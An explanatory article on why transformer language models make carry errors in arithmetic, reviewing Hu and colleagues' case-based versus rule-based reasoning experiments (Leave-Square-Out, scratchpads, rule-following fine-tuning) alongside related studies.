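# Case-based reasoning as an explanation of transformers' carry errors in arithmetic

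## What is a carry, and what would it mean to add by cases or by rule?

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one piece at a time. When they do arithmetic without a calculator or other program, many of their mistakes occur where one column of digits has to pass an amount, called the carry, to the next. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that transformers fail at addition because they answer a new sum by relying on similar sums from their training and do not learn the procedure that children learn at school. The paper calls this case-based reasoning. Other researchers attribute carry errors to a patchwork of partial rules, to an algorithm that the network has only partly learned, or to the way models split numbers and write them out.

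### Carries in addition

Number the columns of a sum from the right, starting at 0, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two digits in column $i$. Column addition repeats one step:

$$t_i = a_i + b_i + c_i, \qquad s_i = t_i \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor t_i / 10 \rfloor, \qquad c_0 = 0$$

The column total $t_i$ includes the carry-in $c_i$ from the column to the right. The answer digit $s_i$ is the remainder when $t_i$ is divided by 10, and the next carry is the number of whole tens in $t_i$. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) gives the same recursion for any number of addends. With two addends a column can total at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1.

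In 47 + 48, the units column totals 7 + 8 + 0 = 15, which gives the digit 5 and a carry of 1. The tens column totals 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, which gives the digit 9 and no carry. The answer is 95.

Without carries, each digit of a sum would depend only on the two digits in its column, and a table of 100 entries would be enough to add any two numbers. Carries make a digit depend on the columns to its right as well. For example, 555 + 444 is 999, but 555 + 445 is 1000, so raising the last digit of one number by one changes every digit of the answer.

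Two random digits form 100 equally likely pairs. In 45 of them the digits add up to 10 or more, so the column produces a carry whether or not it receives one. *Minimizing the number of carries in addition* (Alon, 2012) gives this share as $(b-1)/2b$ for numbers in base $b$. In another 45 pairs the digits add up to 8 or less, and the column never produces a carry. In the remaining ten pairs the digits add up to 9, and the column produces a carry only if it receives one. The chance of a carry out of a column is therefore 0.45 plus a tenth of the chance of a carry into it. No carry enters the rightmost column, so the chance of a carry out is 45% for that column, 49.5% for the next and 49.95% for the third. These values match the formula $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 10^{-j})$ for the $j$-th column in *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (Diaconis and Fulman, 2008). A column in the middle of a long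 sum thus receives a carry about half the time.

Long carry chains are rare in random sums. A carry passes through the next $k$ columns only if the digits in each of them add up to 9, which has probability $10^{-k}$. In 999 + 1, for example, the carry from the units column passes through two more columns, which only one carry in a hundred does in random sums. A model trained on randomly drawn sums therefore gets many examples of carries but very few of long chains.

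Even in short sums, some carry counts are much more common than others. When random three-digit numbers are added, about 17% of problems have no carry, about 14% have three, and the rest have one or two. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that balancing the number of carries and the lengths of the numbers in the training set helped their models learn addition better.

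In at least some large models, addition errors cluster at carries. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 sums of numbers with up to 100 digits. For each wrong answer, they took the leftmost wrong digit and looked at the column to its right. In the two most common patterns by far, the digit was one too high when that column totaled 9, or one too low when it totaled 10. At these totals, a difference of one decides whether a carry occurs. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went wrong more often by shifting one number against the other than by mishandling carries.

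### Carries in multiplication

In long multiplication a column collects several products of digits. In the notation used above, the recursion that Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write down has the column total

$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + c_k$$

and the digit and the next carry follow from $t_k$ as in addition. The carry can now be much larger than 1. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, use the tens column of 99 × 99 to illustrate this; the full calculation runs as follows.

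| Column | Digit products | Carry-in | Total | Digit | Next carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 81 | 0 | 81 | 1 | 8 |
| Tens | 81 + 81 | 8 | 170 | 0 | 17 |
| Hundreds | 81 | 17 | 98 | 8 | 9 |
| Thousands | none | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The answer is 9801. Every digit depends on all the products in its own column and in the columns to its right. When you multiply two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit already depends on ten products.

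One can also multiply each digit of a number by the whole of another number. Diaconis and Fulman do this for 26 × 1423: 26 × 3 = 78 gives a carry of 7, then 26 × 2 + 7 = 59 gives 5, and the next two carries are 10 and 3. If the number multiplied by 26 is long and random, the carries from 0 to 25 become equally likely, so a guess about the carry is right one time in 26, compared with half the time when adding two numbers. Bolton and colleagues found that accuracy in multiplication fell as more columns produced a carry, except for products of three-digit and four-digit numbers, where there were too few problems without carries to make a comparison.

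### How a transformer reads and writes numbers

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two of the models that Baeumel and colleagues studied, treat each digit as a token, while Llama-3 usually groups three digits into one. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then adds one of them to the text and repeats the process. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues point out in *Show Your Work* (2021) that the number of layers is fixed, so the network cannot do more computation on a harder problem before it produces an output.

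The model writes the answer highest digit first, but carries move up from the lowest digit. For 47 + 48, a model with single-digit tokens has to write the 9 before the 5, and the 9 is correct only because 7 + 8 is more than 9. A carry can also start further away. In 147 + 255 = 402, the middle digits add up to 9, so the leading 4 depends on the last digits, 7 and 5. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) gives the example 555 + 448 = 1003, where the first digit depends on a carry that passes through every column.

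Lee and colleagues state the mismatch in two lemmas. To guarantee a correct answer on every input, a procedure that writes the highest digit first must have access to all the digits of both numbers from the start. A procedure that writes the lowest digit first needs only two digits and a carry at each step. In a random sum, however, the next column to the right determines the carry 90% of the time, and the next two columns determine it 99% of the time, so a model can score well without having the full procedure.

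They also tested the effect of digit order. A transformer with about 10.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), starting from random values, learned three-digit addition from examples. With the answer's digits in the usual order, its accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 examples. With the digits reversed, it learned to add perfectly from around 2,500. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the order in which the answer is written. The experiment doesn't show whether the successful model had learned a rule or whether reversing the digits had only made neighbouring examples easier to use.

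### Three terms from the experiments

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. For most of their experiments, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. In the addition task, the model received a sum "a + b", with both numbers between 0 and 99, and had to output only the result, called a direct answer. There are 10,000 such sums, and the model went through its training set 100 times.

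A random training-test split holds out a random part of the problems for testing and trains the model on the rest. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 70% of the sums, and it reached 100% accuracy on the others. This rules out a model that can only repeat sums from its training set, but it rules out little else, because a random split leaves almost every test problem surrounded by training problems. Suppose the sums are laid out in a grid, with $a$ along one side and $b$ along the other. Away from the edges, each sum has eight immediate neighbours, and the chance that all eight are missing from the training set is about $0.3^8$, or 7 in 100,000. Among the roughly 3,000 test problems, fewer than one would be expected to have no neighbour in the training set.

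A scratchpad is the written working between a question and its answer. Nye and colleagues introduced the term for transformers and trained models to write out the steps of long addition as text. For 29 + 57, the model first writes a line for the units, with the digit 6 and a carry of 1, then a line for the tens, where 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 and a carry of 0, and finally the answer, 86. The model works through the columns from right to left, so it has written each carry before it adds the next column. This removes the conflict between writing order and carry order, provided that the model gets each line right.

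### Case-based and rule-based reasoning

Hu and colleagues distinguish case-based from rule-based reasoning by whether accuracy drops when an experimenter removes similar examples from the training data. If a model answers 47 + 48 correctly but fails after being retrained without sums of nearby numbers, it was relying on those sums, and its reasoning on this problem is case-based. If accuracy holds up however the problems are divided between training and test, the model is probably reasoning by rule. The training set must still contain whatever a learner would need to find the rule, including at least every token that appears in the test.

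Case-based reasoning here describes a model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues say they do not mean an algorithm that looks up similar cases in a database. A trained transformer has no such database. The training examples influence its parameters but need not be stored there in readable form. A curve fitted to data points is similar. If deleting any cluster of points before fitting makes the curve badly wrong in that region, then the curve depends on nearby cases in the relevant sense, even though it stores none of them. Whether removing examples can distinguish case-based from rule-based reasoning is open to dispute.

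Adding by rule also requires memorising some facts. To work out 42 + 57 column by column, one has to know already that 2 + 7 = 9 and that 4 + 5 = 9. Hu and colleagues call such basic facts unit rules. A model that knows 42 + 57 = 99 only because it has seen that sum also has unit rules, but they are whole problems. Both kinds of reasoning therefore involve memorising, and they differ in how much. Hu and colleagues say a model reasons by rule if the set of unit rules it needs is finite and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover it.

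Column addition requires 200 facts, such as 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, one for each combination of two digits and a carry-in of 0 or 1. These are enough to add numbers of any length. A table of whole problems would need 10,000 entries for sums up to 99 + 99, a million for sums up to 999 + 999, and a hundred times more with each further digit. The criterion is still a little imprecise, because a training set can cover all 10,000 of the smaller problems, and a complete table of them would meet the criterion if nobody ever asked about longer sums.

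It also matters whether the model can apply a fact learned in one column to the others. If it has to learn facts such as 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 separately for the tens, the hundreds and every further column, no finite training set covers numbers of every length.

### Where the errors should fall

If a model adds by cases, a carry is not difficult in itself. The model should get 47 + 48 right if it has trained on nearby sums such as 46 + 48 and 47 + 49, and wrong if the training set has a large enough gap around 47 + 48. Errors should be most common in the middle of the gap and less common towards its edges, where trained sums are closer. Hu and colleagues looked for this pattern by leaving a square block of the grid of sums out of the training set.

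Carries make adding by cases harder for two reasons. First, neighbouring sums can have answers that look quite different. For example, 47 + 42 is 89 and 47 + 43 is 90, so a model that continues the pattern of the eighties one step too far gets the tens digit wrong. Second, long chains of carries are rare, so a sum that has one will have few similar sums in a random training set. With a scratchpad, the relevant cases are single lines of working rather than whole sums. Errors should then occur on sums that contain a line the model never saw in training, such as 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column.

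If a model adds by rule, its accuracy should not depend on where the gap in the training sums is, as long as the remaining sums cover the unit rules. If it lacks one unit rule, it should fail on every sum that uses that rule, including sums far from the gap. If it has all the unit rules but occasionally misapplies one, its errors should become more common as numbers get longer, because longer sums take more steps.

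Errors that cluster at carries therefore fit several explanations. A model that follows the school procedure but looks at only one column to the right would also make errors on long chains of carries. The case-based account more specifically predicts that a model will get the same sum, with the same carry, right or wrong depending on whether similar sums were in its training data.

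## What happens when a block of addition problems is left out of training?

After a random split, almost every test sum has neighbours in the training set. Hu and colleagues tested whether a model needs those neighbours by removing a whole block of them, a method they call Leave-Square-Out.

### The removed square

On the grid of sums, choose a centre $(u, v)$ and a side length $l$. The test set is then

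$$\{(a, b) : |a - u| \le l/2 \ \text{ and } \ |b - v| \le l/2\}$$

and the model trains on all the other sums. In the main addition experiment, the centre is (50, 50) and the side length is 20. The square contains every sum in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60. That makes 21 × 21 = 441 of the 10,000 sums. The sum in the middle, 50 + 50, is eleven steps away from the nearest training sums, such as 39 + 50 and 50 + 61.

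Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2-medium (355 million parameters) on the remaining 9,559 sums. They then sampled ten direct answers to each sum and recorded the share that were right.

With a random split, both models answered every test sum correctly. With the square removed, they trained on more than 95% of the sums but still failed in the middle of the square, though not near its edges. On a map of accuracy over the grid, these failures form a dark patch called the hole. A shortage of training data cannot explain the failures, because 7,000 randomly chosen sums had been enough.

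The training set leaves out only sums in which both numbers are from 40 to 60. Each of these numbers still appears as the first number in 79 training sums and as the second number in 79 others. The answers to the omitted sums also appear in training. For example, 78 training sums equal 100, including 39 + 61.

In principle, this gap is easy to fill by interpolation. The sum goes up by one with each step along either side of the grid, so a straight line from 39 + 50 = 89 to 61 + 50 = 111 gives 100 at 50 + 50. GPT-2 evidently had not learned this simple pattern well enough to apply it everywhere. The maps do not show how far off its answers were, because they plot accuracy, and 99 and 7 are both marked wrong for 50 + 50.

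### Numbers without digits

These holes are only indirectly relevant to carry errors, because GPT-2 reads and writes such small numbers whole, not digit by digit. The blog post *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) maps how GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, handles the first 10,000 whole numbers. Every number up to about 520 has its own token. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, give 520 as the limit for GPT-2-XL and chose the range of their sums to stay within it. Another post, *bpe blues +*, reports that one- and two-digit numbers are also single tokens when a space precedes them.

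For 47 + 48, GPT-2 receives one symbol for 47 and another for 48, and it has to output a single symbol for 95. It does not receive the 7 and the 8 as separate digits, and it does not have to write the 9 before working out the 5, so no carry passes from one written digit to another. The network might still compute something like a carry internally. Zhou and colleagues found that the vectors GPT-2-XL uses to represent numbers contain patterns that repeat every ten numbers, so information about the last digit is available to it. Leave-Square-Out on direct answers measures only whether the final answer is right.

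The positions of the failures also do not suggest that carries are especially difficult for the model. Hu and colleagues describe the failures by their distance from the edge of the square, and the middle of the square contains sums both with a carry out of the units column, such as 47 + 48, and without one, such as 51 + 52. The failures coincided with carries only when the model wrote out its working in a scratchpad.

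*Integer tokenization is insane* concludes from the tokenizer that GPT-2 has to memorise sums such as 54 + 72 = 126 one by one. GPT-2's success on the random split counts against this, because the model could extend what it had learned to new pairs of numbers. In the Leave-Square-Out test, however, it could do so only for pairs close to those it was trained on.

### Other tasks

Hu and colleagues ran the same comparison on four more tasks:

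- **Addition modulo 113.** The answer is the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by 113, so 60 + 60 gives 7. Both numbers run from 0 to 112, and the removed square has its centre at (56, 56).
- **Base-9 addition.** The numbers are written in base 9, where a column carries at 9 instead of 10. In this notation 47 + 48 is 106.
- **A linear function.** The model has to output $a + 2b + 3$. Hu and colleagues call the task linear regression, though the formula is the same for every problem.
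- **The chicken-and-rabbit problem.** A question in ordinary English gives the number of heads and legs on a farm and asks how many rabbits and chickens there are. With 10 heads and 28 legs, the answer is 4 rabbits and 6 chickens.

GPT-2 reached 100% accuracy on each of these tasks when the training and test problems were split at random, but its accuracy fell when a square of problems was left out of training. For modular addition, base-9 addition and the linear function, the failures again formed a hole inside the square. Some of these tasks must have been much rarer than ordinary addition in GPT-2's original training text. The holes are therefore not limited to familiar sums, and they do not depend on where a column carries.

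### How large does the gap have to be?

If a model relies on nearby sums, leaving a small block of problems out of training should do little harm. Hu and colleagues tested this for addition by leaving out squares of four different side lengths. The distances in the table assume a square centred on (50, 50).

| Side length | Sums removed | Share of all sums | Steps from the centre to the nearest training sum |
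|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 121 | 1.2% | 6 |
| 20 | 441 | 4.4% | 11 |
| 30 | 961 | 9.6% | 16 |
| 40 | 1,681 | 16.8% | 21 |

GPT-2 answered every sum in the left-out square correctly when the side length was 10, but its accuracy fell as the square grew. Even the largest square left 83% of the sums for training, more than the random split did, so the position of the missing sums matters more than their number. The fall in accuracy with size is the strongest evidence in the experiment that the model relies on nearby training sums. A model that had learned addition as a rule should do equally well at all four side lengths, and one that could only repeat its training sums should fail at all four.

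GPT-2-medium generally did better than GPT-2 when the left-out block had a side length of 20 or more, but worse at a side length of 10. It still had the hole, despite having nearly three times as many parameters. Holes also appeared in all but one of the set-ups tested with the much larger Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

### Other possible causes

To check that the result did not depend on removing the middle of the grid, Hu and colleagues removed three squares at random locations, with side lengths between 20 and 40, and found holes there too. Random squares can also show whether the model uses the fact that order doesn't matter in addition. A square centred on (50, 50) removes both 47 + 48 and 48 + 47, but one centred on (25, 70) would remove 25 + 70 and leave 70 + 25 in the training set. A model that treated the two as the same sum could use one to answer the other. Holes in squares of this kind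 suggest that GPT-2 made little use of reversed sums.

To test the effect of more data, the range of both numbers was extended to 200 and then to 500. The largest version had 250,000 sums, 25 times as many as before, and the hole in the model's accuracy remained. However, the omitted square was enlarged in proportion, to a side length of 100, so the sum at its centre was 51 steps from the nearest training sum. The experiment shows that a larger training set does not make the model learn addition as a rule, but not whether the extra sums would have helped with a gap of the original size.

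Removing the original square also makes numbers such as 50 appear in fewer training sums than numbers such as 10, so the model might have learned the rarer numbers less well. Hu and colleagues repeated sums with the rarer numbers until all numbers and digits were about equally frequent, but the hole remained.

GPT-2's earlier training on internet text was not needed to produce the hole. A GPT-2 network trained from random starting values on base-9 addition learned more slowly but reached over 98% accuracy on a random split, and it also showed a clear hole when a square was left out of training.

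Too much fine-tuning doesn't seem to explain the holes. If the model had first learned a general rule and then lost it by fitting its training sums too closely, it should have been able to answer the sums in the square early on, but Hu and colleagues found no sign of this. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for 1 to 10 epochs, or passes through the training set, and then for 20, 30 and so on up to 100. After one or two epochs, accuracy was very low on both training and test sums. After more than about four, the holes were obvious.

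A second group has since reproduced the main result. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open 1.1-billion-parameter model, for 500 epochs on addition modulo 113 and on the linear function $a + 2b + 3$. Accuracy was close to 100% on the training problems and nearly zero in the centre of the square.

Dong and colleagues also tested a modified transformer of the same size, which they had built to handle repeating patterns better. It applies sine and cosine functions to part of the input to each attention layer, where the network combines information from different tokens. This model had no obvious hole on either task. A gap in the training data therefore does not have to produce a gap in what a network can do, and the network's design also matters. The researchers conclude that their design has a stronger tendency to learn rules, but sine and cosine functions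 may simply suit arithmetic, since last digits and remainders repeat at regular intervals. The two models had also been pretrained differently, so the added functions are not the only difference between them.

### Networks that are known to learn an algorithm

The most demanding control uses a task that researchers had already found small transformers solving by a general method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained single-layer networks to add modulo 59. The networks learn a separate vector for each of the 59 numbers, so this task involves no digits either.

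In many of the trained networks the vectors lie on circles, like the hours on a clock face. The number $a$ has the coordinates $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ is a whole multiple of $2\pi/59$, so that counting up by 59 leads back to the starting point. Some networks then add the two angles by means of the identity

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

and its counterpart for the sine. They give each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos w(a + b - c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm.

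Other networks use what they call the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the average of the two vectors. The score becomes

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \, \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The first factor is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre and gives little information about the answer. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $w$. In one Pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats Clock and Pizza as two versions of one method, in which each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers and the groups combined identify one.

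Either algorithm works for any pair of numbers once the network has a good vector for each number, so if a network learned one of the algorithms exactly, it should not matter much which pairs were missing from training. Hu and colleagues reused Zhong and colleagues' model and training settings and changed only the train-test split. They removed a square with side length 16 around (29, 29), which contains 289 of the 3,481 problems, and trained five networks for 20,000 epochs. Each of the 17 numbers in the square still appeared in training with 42 partners on either side of the plus sign.

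The networks again had areas of low accuracy inside the square of left-out problems. Test accuracy rose after the networks had fitted their training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking, but it stayed well below training accuracy. The same kind of network reaches 100% test accuracy when it is trained on a random 80% of the problems.

So even in a set-up that can produce a general algorithm, a network's success on new problems depends on which problems it was trained on. What the five networks learned is less certain, because Hu and colleagues reported the networks' accuracy but did not look for circles or angles inside them. The networks may have learned an imperfect version of the Clock or Pizza algorithm that fails for some pairs, or something else. Zhong and colleagues had found that small changes in a network's settings could lead to a different algorithm.

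What counts as a nearby problem is also less clear here than for GPT-2. A network that learns its number vectors only from these sums starts with no information that 29 lies between 28 and 30. At the start of training, the removed square is only a set of 17 numbers that never appear together. Consecutive numbers need not be next to each other on the circles that form later. On one of the circles that Zhong and colleagues describe, 0 and 1 are 17 places apart. The result therefore shows dependence on the training problems more clearly than it shows dependence on numerically close ones.

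### Similar examples in the prompt

Hu and colleagues also tested how GPT-3.5 learned from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. The task was to add two three-digit numbers in base 9, which the model did correctly only 8.8% of the time without examples. For each test sum, the prompt contained ten solved examples with written working. Five were random, and five differed from the test sum in only one digit.

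Hu and colleagues selected 14 sums that the model rarely solved without examples and on which the ten examples improved accuracy by more than 80%. They then hid each of the 31 possible combinations of the similar examples, and did the same with the random ones. They used the resulting accuracies to calculate how much each example contributed. The similar examples contributed more than the random ones in all 14 sums. They conclude that on an unfamiliar task the model takes shortcuts from similar cases instead of working out the general rule from the examples.

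Unlike the sums given to GPT-2, these had working that showed each column and its carry, so the model may have copied lines from similar examples. Suppose the test sum is 236 + 325, which is 562 in base 9, and a similar example is 236 + 315, which is 552. The units and hundreds columns are the same in both, so the model could copy the working for those columns, including the carry out of the units, and calculate only the tens. Five random examples would seldom contain the same lines. A model that could add in base 9 by rule, though unreliably, would therefore also lose accuracy when the similar examples were hidden. The choice of problems matters as well, since all 14 were sums on which GPT-3.5 did badly alone and examples helped a great deal.

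## What changes when the model writes out its steps or is given the rule?

In the experiments above, GPT-2 gave only the result of each sum, so it never had to write down a carry. Hu and colleagues also trained it to write a scratchpad first, and when they repeated the Leave-Square-Out test, its failures this time followed the carries.

### Triangular holes

Each line of the scratchpad contains the digits still to be added, the part of the answer found so far and the current carry, marked C. A comment between the lines records the addition. In this format, the working for 47 + 48 is:

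```
47+48,,C:0
# added 7+8+0=5
4+4,5,C:1
# added 4+4+1=9
+,95,C:0
```

The third number in each comment is the carry-in, and the number after the equals sign is only the answer digit. The 1 in 15 appears as the carry on the next line.

With a square of side length 20, the hole became two triangles, one small and one large, in which accuracy was close to zero. Their long sides lie along carry boundaries, the lines on the grid of sums where a column starts to produce a carry. Hu and colleagues explain the triangles with three sums:

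- **42 + 43.** The units step is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, with no carry. The tens step is 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. GPT-2 gets the answer, 85, right.
- **47 + 48.** The units step gives 5 and a carry of 1, so the tens step is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. GPT-2 gets this sum wrong. No training sum has 4 + 4 + 1 in its tens column.
- **57 + 58.** The units step again gives 5 and a carry of 1. The tens step is 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, which gives the digit 1 and a carry into the hundreds. GPT-2 gets this wrong too, and no training sum has two fives in its tens column.

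Distance from the training sums cannot explain these failures. The sums 44 + 45 and 45 + 45 are next to each other on the grid, but only the second requires a carry from the units column, and the edge of the small triangle runs between them.

### Which steps are missing from training?

Hu and colleagues do not list which of the 200 facts of column addition are lost when the square is removed, but the list follows from the square's definition.

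The units column never receives a carry, and the remaining training sums still contain all 100 pairs of digits there, so they include every fact with a carry-in of 0. For example, 14 + 24 includes 4 + 4 + 0. With two-digit numbers, a carry-in of 1 can occur only in the tens column, and the square removes every sum in which both tens digits are 4 or 5. The training sums therefore lack four of the 200 facts: 4 + 4 + 1, 4 + 5 + 1, 5 + 4 + 1 and 5 + 5 + 1.

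The table groups the sums in the square by their tens step. It leaves out the 41 sums that include the number 60, because the model can still learn their tens steps from sums with 61 to 69. The results for 42 + 43, 47 + 48 and 57 + 58 come from the paper, and the others follow from its description of the triangles.

| Tens step | Example | Sums in the square | Still in training, in the units column? | GPT-2's result |
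|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 + 0 | 42 + 43 | 55 | Yes | Right |
| 4 + 5 + 0 or 5 + 4 + 0 | 42 + 53 | 110 | Yes | Right |
| 4 + 4 + 1 | 47 + 48 | 45 | No | Wrong (small triangle) |
| 4 + 5 + 1 or 5 + 4 + 1 | 47 + 58 | 90 | No | Wrong (large triangle) |
| 5 + 5 + 1 | 57 + 58 | 45 | No | Wrong (large triangle) |
| 5 + 5 + 0 | 52 + 53 | 55 | Yes | Wrong (large triangle) |

If GPT-2 failed only where a fact was missing, it would fail on 180 sums, in four triangles of 45. If it could use each fact only in the column where it had learned that fact, it would fail on all 400 sums in the table. The two triangles fit neither prediction. A single large triangle with its long side on the line $a + b = 100$ must include the sums that need 5 + 5 + 0, which brings the total to 235.

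So GPT-2 seems to have transferred 4 + 4 + 0 from the units to the tens, but not 5 + 5 + 0. The evidence that it didn't transfer 5 + 5 + 0 is indirect, because 57 + 58 needs 5 + 5 + 1, which is missing anyway. The sum 52 + 53 would be a better test, but the paper doesn't discuss any sum of this kind.

The training set contains everything needed for 52 + 53. The example 15 + 25 shows that 5 + 5 + 0 gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1, and 62 + 63 shows how to write a carry out of the tens column as a new leading digit. One possible explanation for the errors is that 5 + 5 + 0, unlike 4 + 4 + 0, requires the model to get both a digit and a carry right and then write another line. Another is that GPT-2, which reads each number as a single token, judges from the two whole numbers whether the answer will reach 100. The square removes the part of that boundary where both numbers lie between 40 and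 60, so such a judgment could be unreliable there. Examining the model's wrong lines could show which explanation is right, but the published maps show only which answers were wrong.

When the square has a side length of 10, every fact remains in the training data, even 4 + 4 + 1, which occurs in 20 sums. A model that needed only the facts should therefore make no mistakes, but the scratchpad models did worse on this square than the models that gave direct answers. Random slips may partly explain this, since Hu and colleagues sampled the output instead of always taking the most probable token, and a scratchpad has many more tokens to get wrong.

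The same four facts are missing at side lengths of 20 and 30, and 16 are missing at 40. As the square grew, the scratchpad models' accuracy stayed fairly stable, while the accuracy of direct answers fell sharply. From a side length of 20 upwards, the scratchpad models were much more accurate. Writing out the steps therefore removed most of the dependence on nearby sums, but the models still depended on particular steps.

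GPT-2 did not work out 4 + 4 + 1 from its training examples, even though they included 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 and showed a carry-in raising the total by one for 96 other pairs of digits. Whether such a missing step counts as a missing case or a gap in a rule is a separate question.

### Training a model to follow a written rule

Hu and colleagues compare the scratchpad to teaching children addition by showing them examples without explaining the steps. They propose Rule-Following Fine-Tuning instead, in which the input includes a short Python program for column addition. The program takes the last digit off each number, adds the two digits and the carry, and repeats until no digits are left.

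The model learns to work through this program in writing, quoting each line of code before following it and recording the values that change. Where the scratchpad has "7+6+0=3", the model now writes out the total as digit1 + digit2 + carry = 7 + 6 + 0 = 13. It no longer has to infer that the third number is a carry or that a 1 was dropped from the total. The text is much longer in this format. For Llama-2-7B, the limit was 64 tokens for direct answers, 512 for scratchpads and 4,096 for rule-following.

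The models were trained to add numbers with one to five digits, then tested on longer ones. Llama-2-7B, trained to follow the rule on at least 150,000 sums (the paper also gives a figure of 500,000), added nine-digit numbers with 91.1% accuracy, compared with less than 40% when trained with a scratchpad. GPT-3.5, trained to follow the rule on only 100 sums, was over 95% accurate on 12-digit numbers. With 100 sums, GPT-3.5 was less accurate after scratchpad training than after training on direct answers. With 5,000 sums, scratchpad training gave higher accuracy than direct answers but lower accuracy than rule-following.

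Testing a model on longer numbers is different from testing it on a left-out square. The 150,000 random sums include each of the 200 facts many times, so Llama-2-7B never needed a fact it hadn't seen in training. Hu and colleagues did not repeat the Leave-Square-Out test with the rule written out, so it is unknown whether the triangles would have disappeared.

The hundred sums used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 are more informative on this point. They contain at most 400 columns to the left of the units, and about half of those receive a carry. A random draw of 200 columns would on average miss about 13 of the 100 addition facts with a carry-in. Because 12-digit sums constantly need such facts, GPT-3.5 must have already known the missing ones or worked them out. The fine-tuning taught it a reliable way to use them. A weaker model, davinci-002, managed only about eight digits after training on the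 same amount of data.

Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Accuracy fell most when the model no longer quoted the code line by line, and it also fell clearly without the short captions describing each part of the working. The fine-tuned model didn't need the program in its input, since removing it made little difference as long as the model still wrote out each rule in its output.

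### Errors that remain

The models trained on rules nearly always chose the right line of code, but they sometimes failed at copying. When told to remove the last digit from the list 9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7, a model occasionally removed two. This happened more often with numbers of more than nine digits.

One of the published failures shows how such a slip can look like a carry error. Llama-2-7B had to add 7,853 and 868,810. In the tens column it should have added 5 and 1, but it took an 8 from the second number instead of the 1. It worked out 5 + 8 = 13, wrote 3 and carried 1, and its final answer was 876,733 instead of 876,663. The hundreds digit is one too high because the wrong digit produced an extra carry, which the model then handled correctly.

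A scratchpad failure on 687,042 + 86,208 is a real carry error. The model wrote 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 for the hundreds but then recorded a carry of 1, which made the thousands digit one too high. The final answers alone don't show that the first model misread a digit and the second recorded a carry that should not have been there.

### Learning to follow rules in general

Because GPT-3.5 succeeded with so few examples, Hu and colleagues suggested that following rules is a general skill that a model can transfer between tasks. Three of the four researchers tested this in a follow-up with new colleagues. In the first version of the follow-up paper, *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 76 tasks with written rules, most of them programming exercises from the website LeetCode. They then trained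 the models on 5,000 short examples of a new task and tested them on examples up to six times as long.

The final version of *Beyond Single-Task* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model reached 95% accuracy on 30-digit addition after fine-tuning on one- to five-digit addition. The first stage did not include addition. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model from 2025, scored 72%, and QwQ-32B scored 32%. Neither had special training for the task, so the comparison shows the value of the training more than a difference in ability.

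Across tasks, a major cause of the remaining errors was that the model repeated its steps the wrong number of times. It either stopped before it had processed every digit or kept going until it ran out of space. The first stage of training reduced these errors. The first version of the paper also reports that, on an exercise that repeatedly adds up the digits of a number, the models still improved on longer inputs when the rule was written in plain English instead of code.

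### Putting the rule in the prompt

Simply telling a model the rule has had much less success. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on sums of two numbers between 0 and $2^{64}$, which has 20 digits. With the basic prompt, the model had to think step by step before answering. Three other prompts added an explanation of column addition, including when to carry, with worked examples such as 1996 + 126.

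For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of solutions with correct carries fell from 74.5% with the basic prompt to between 38% and 55% with the rule. For the older Qwen1.5-7B, it fell from 47% to 6% or less. However, some Llama models improved slightly under one version of the prompt, including Llama-3.2-11B, which rose from 17.4% to 19.7%. Another language model, Phi-4, judged whether the carries in each solution were right, so the scores may reflect some of its mistakes.

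When models had to explain addition in their own words before solving the problem, most did about as well as with the basic prompt, or better. Llama-3.2-11B reached 27.5%. Yan and colleagues conclude that models match familiar patterns and struggle to apply abstract rules. But the basic prompt already asked for written steps, so the experiment compares a model's usual method with one imposed on it. A model could have a sound method of its own and still do worse when told to use another.

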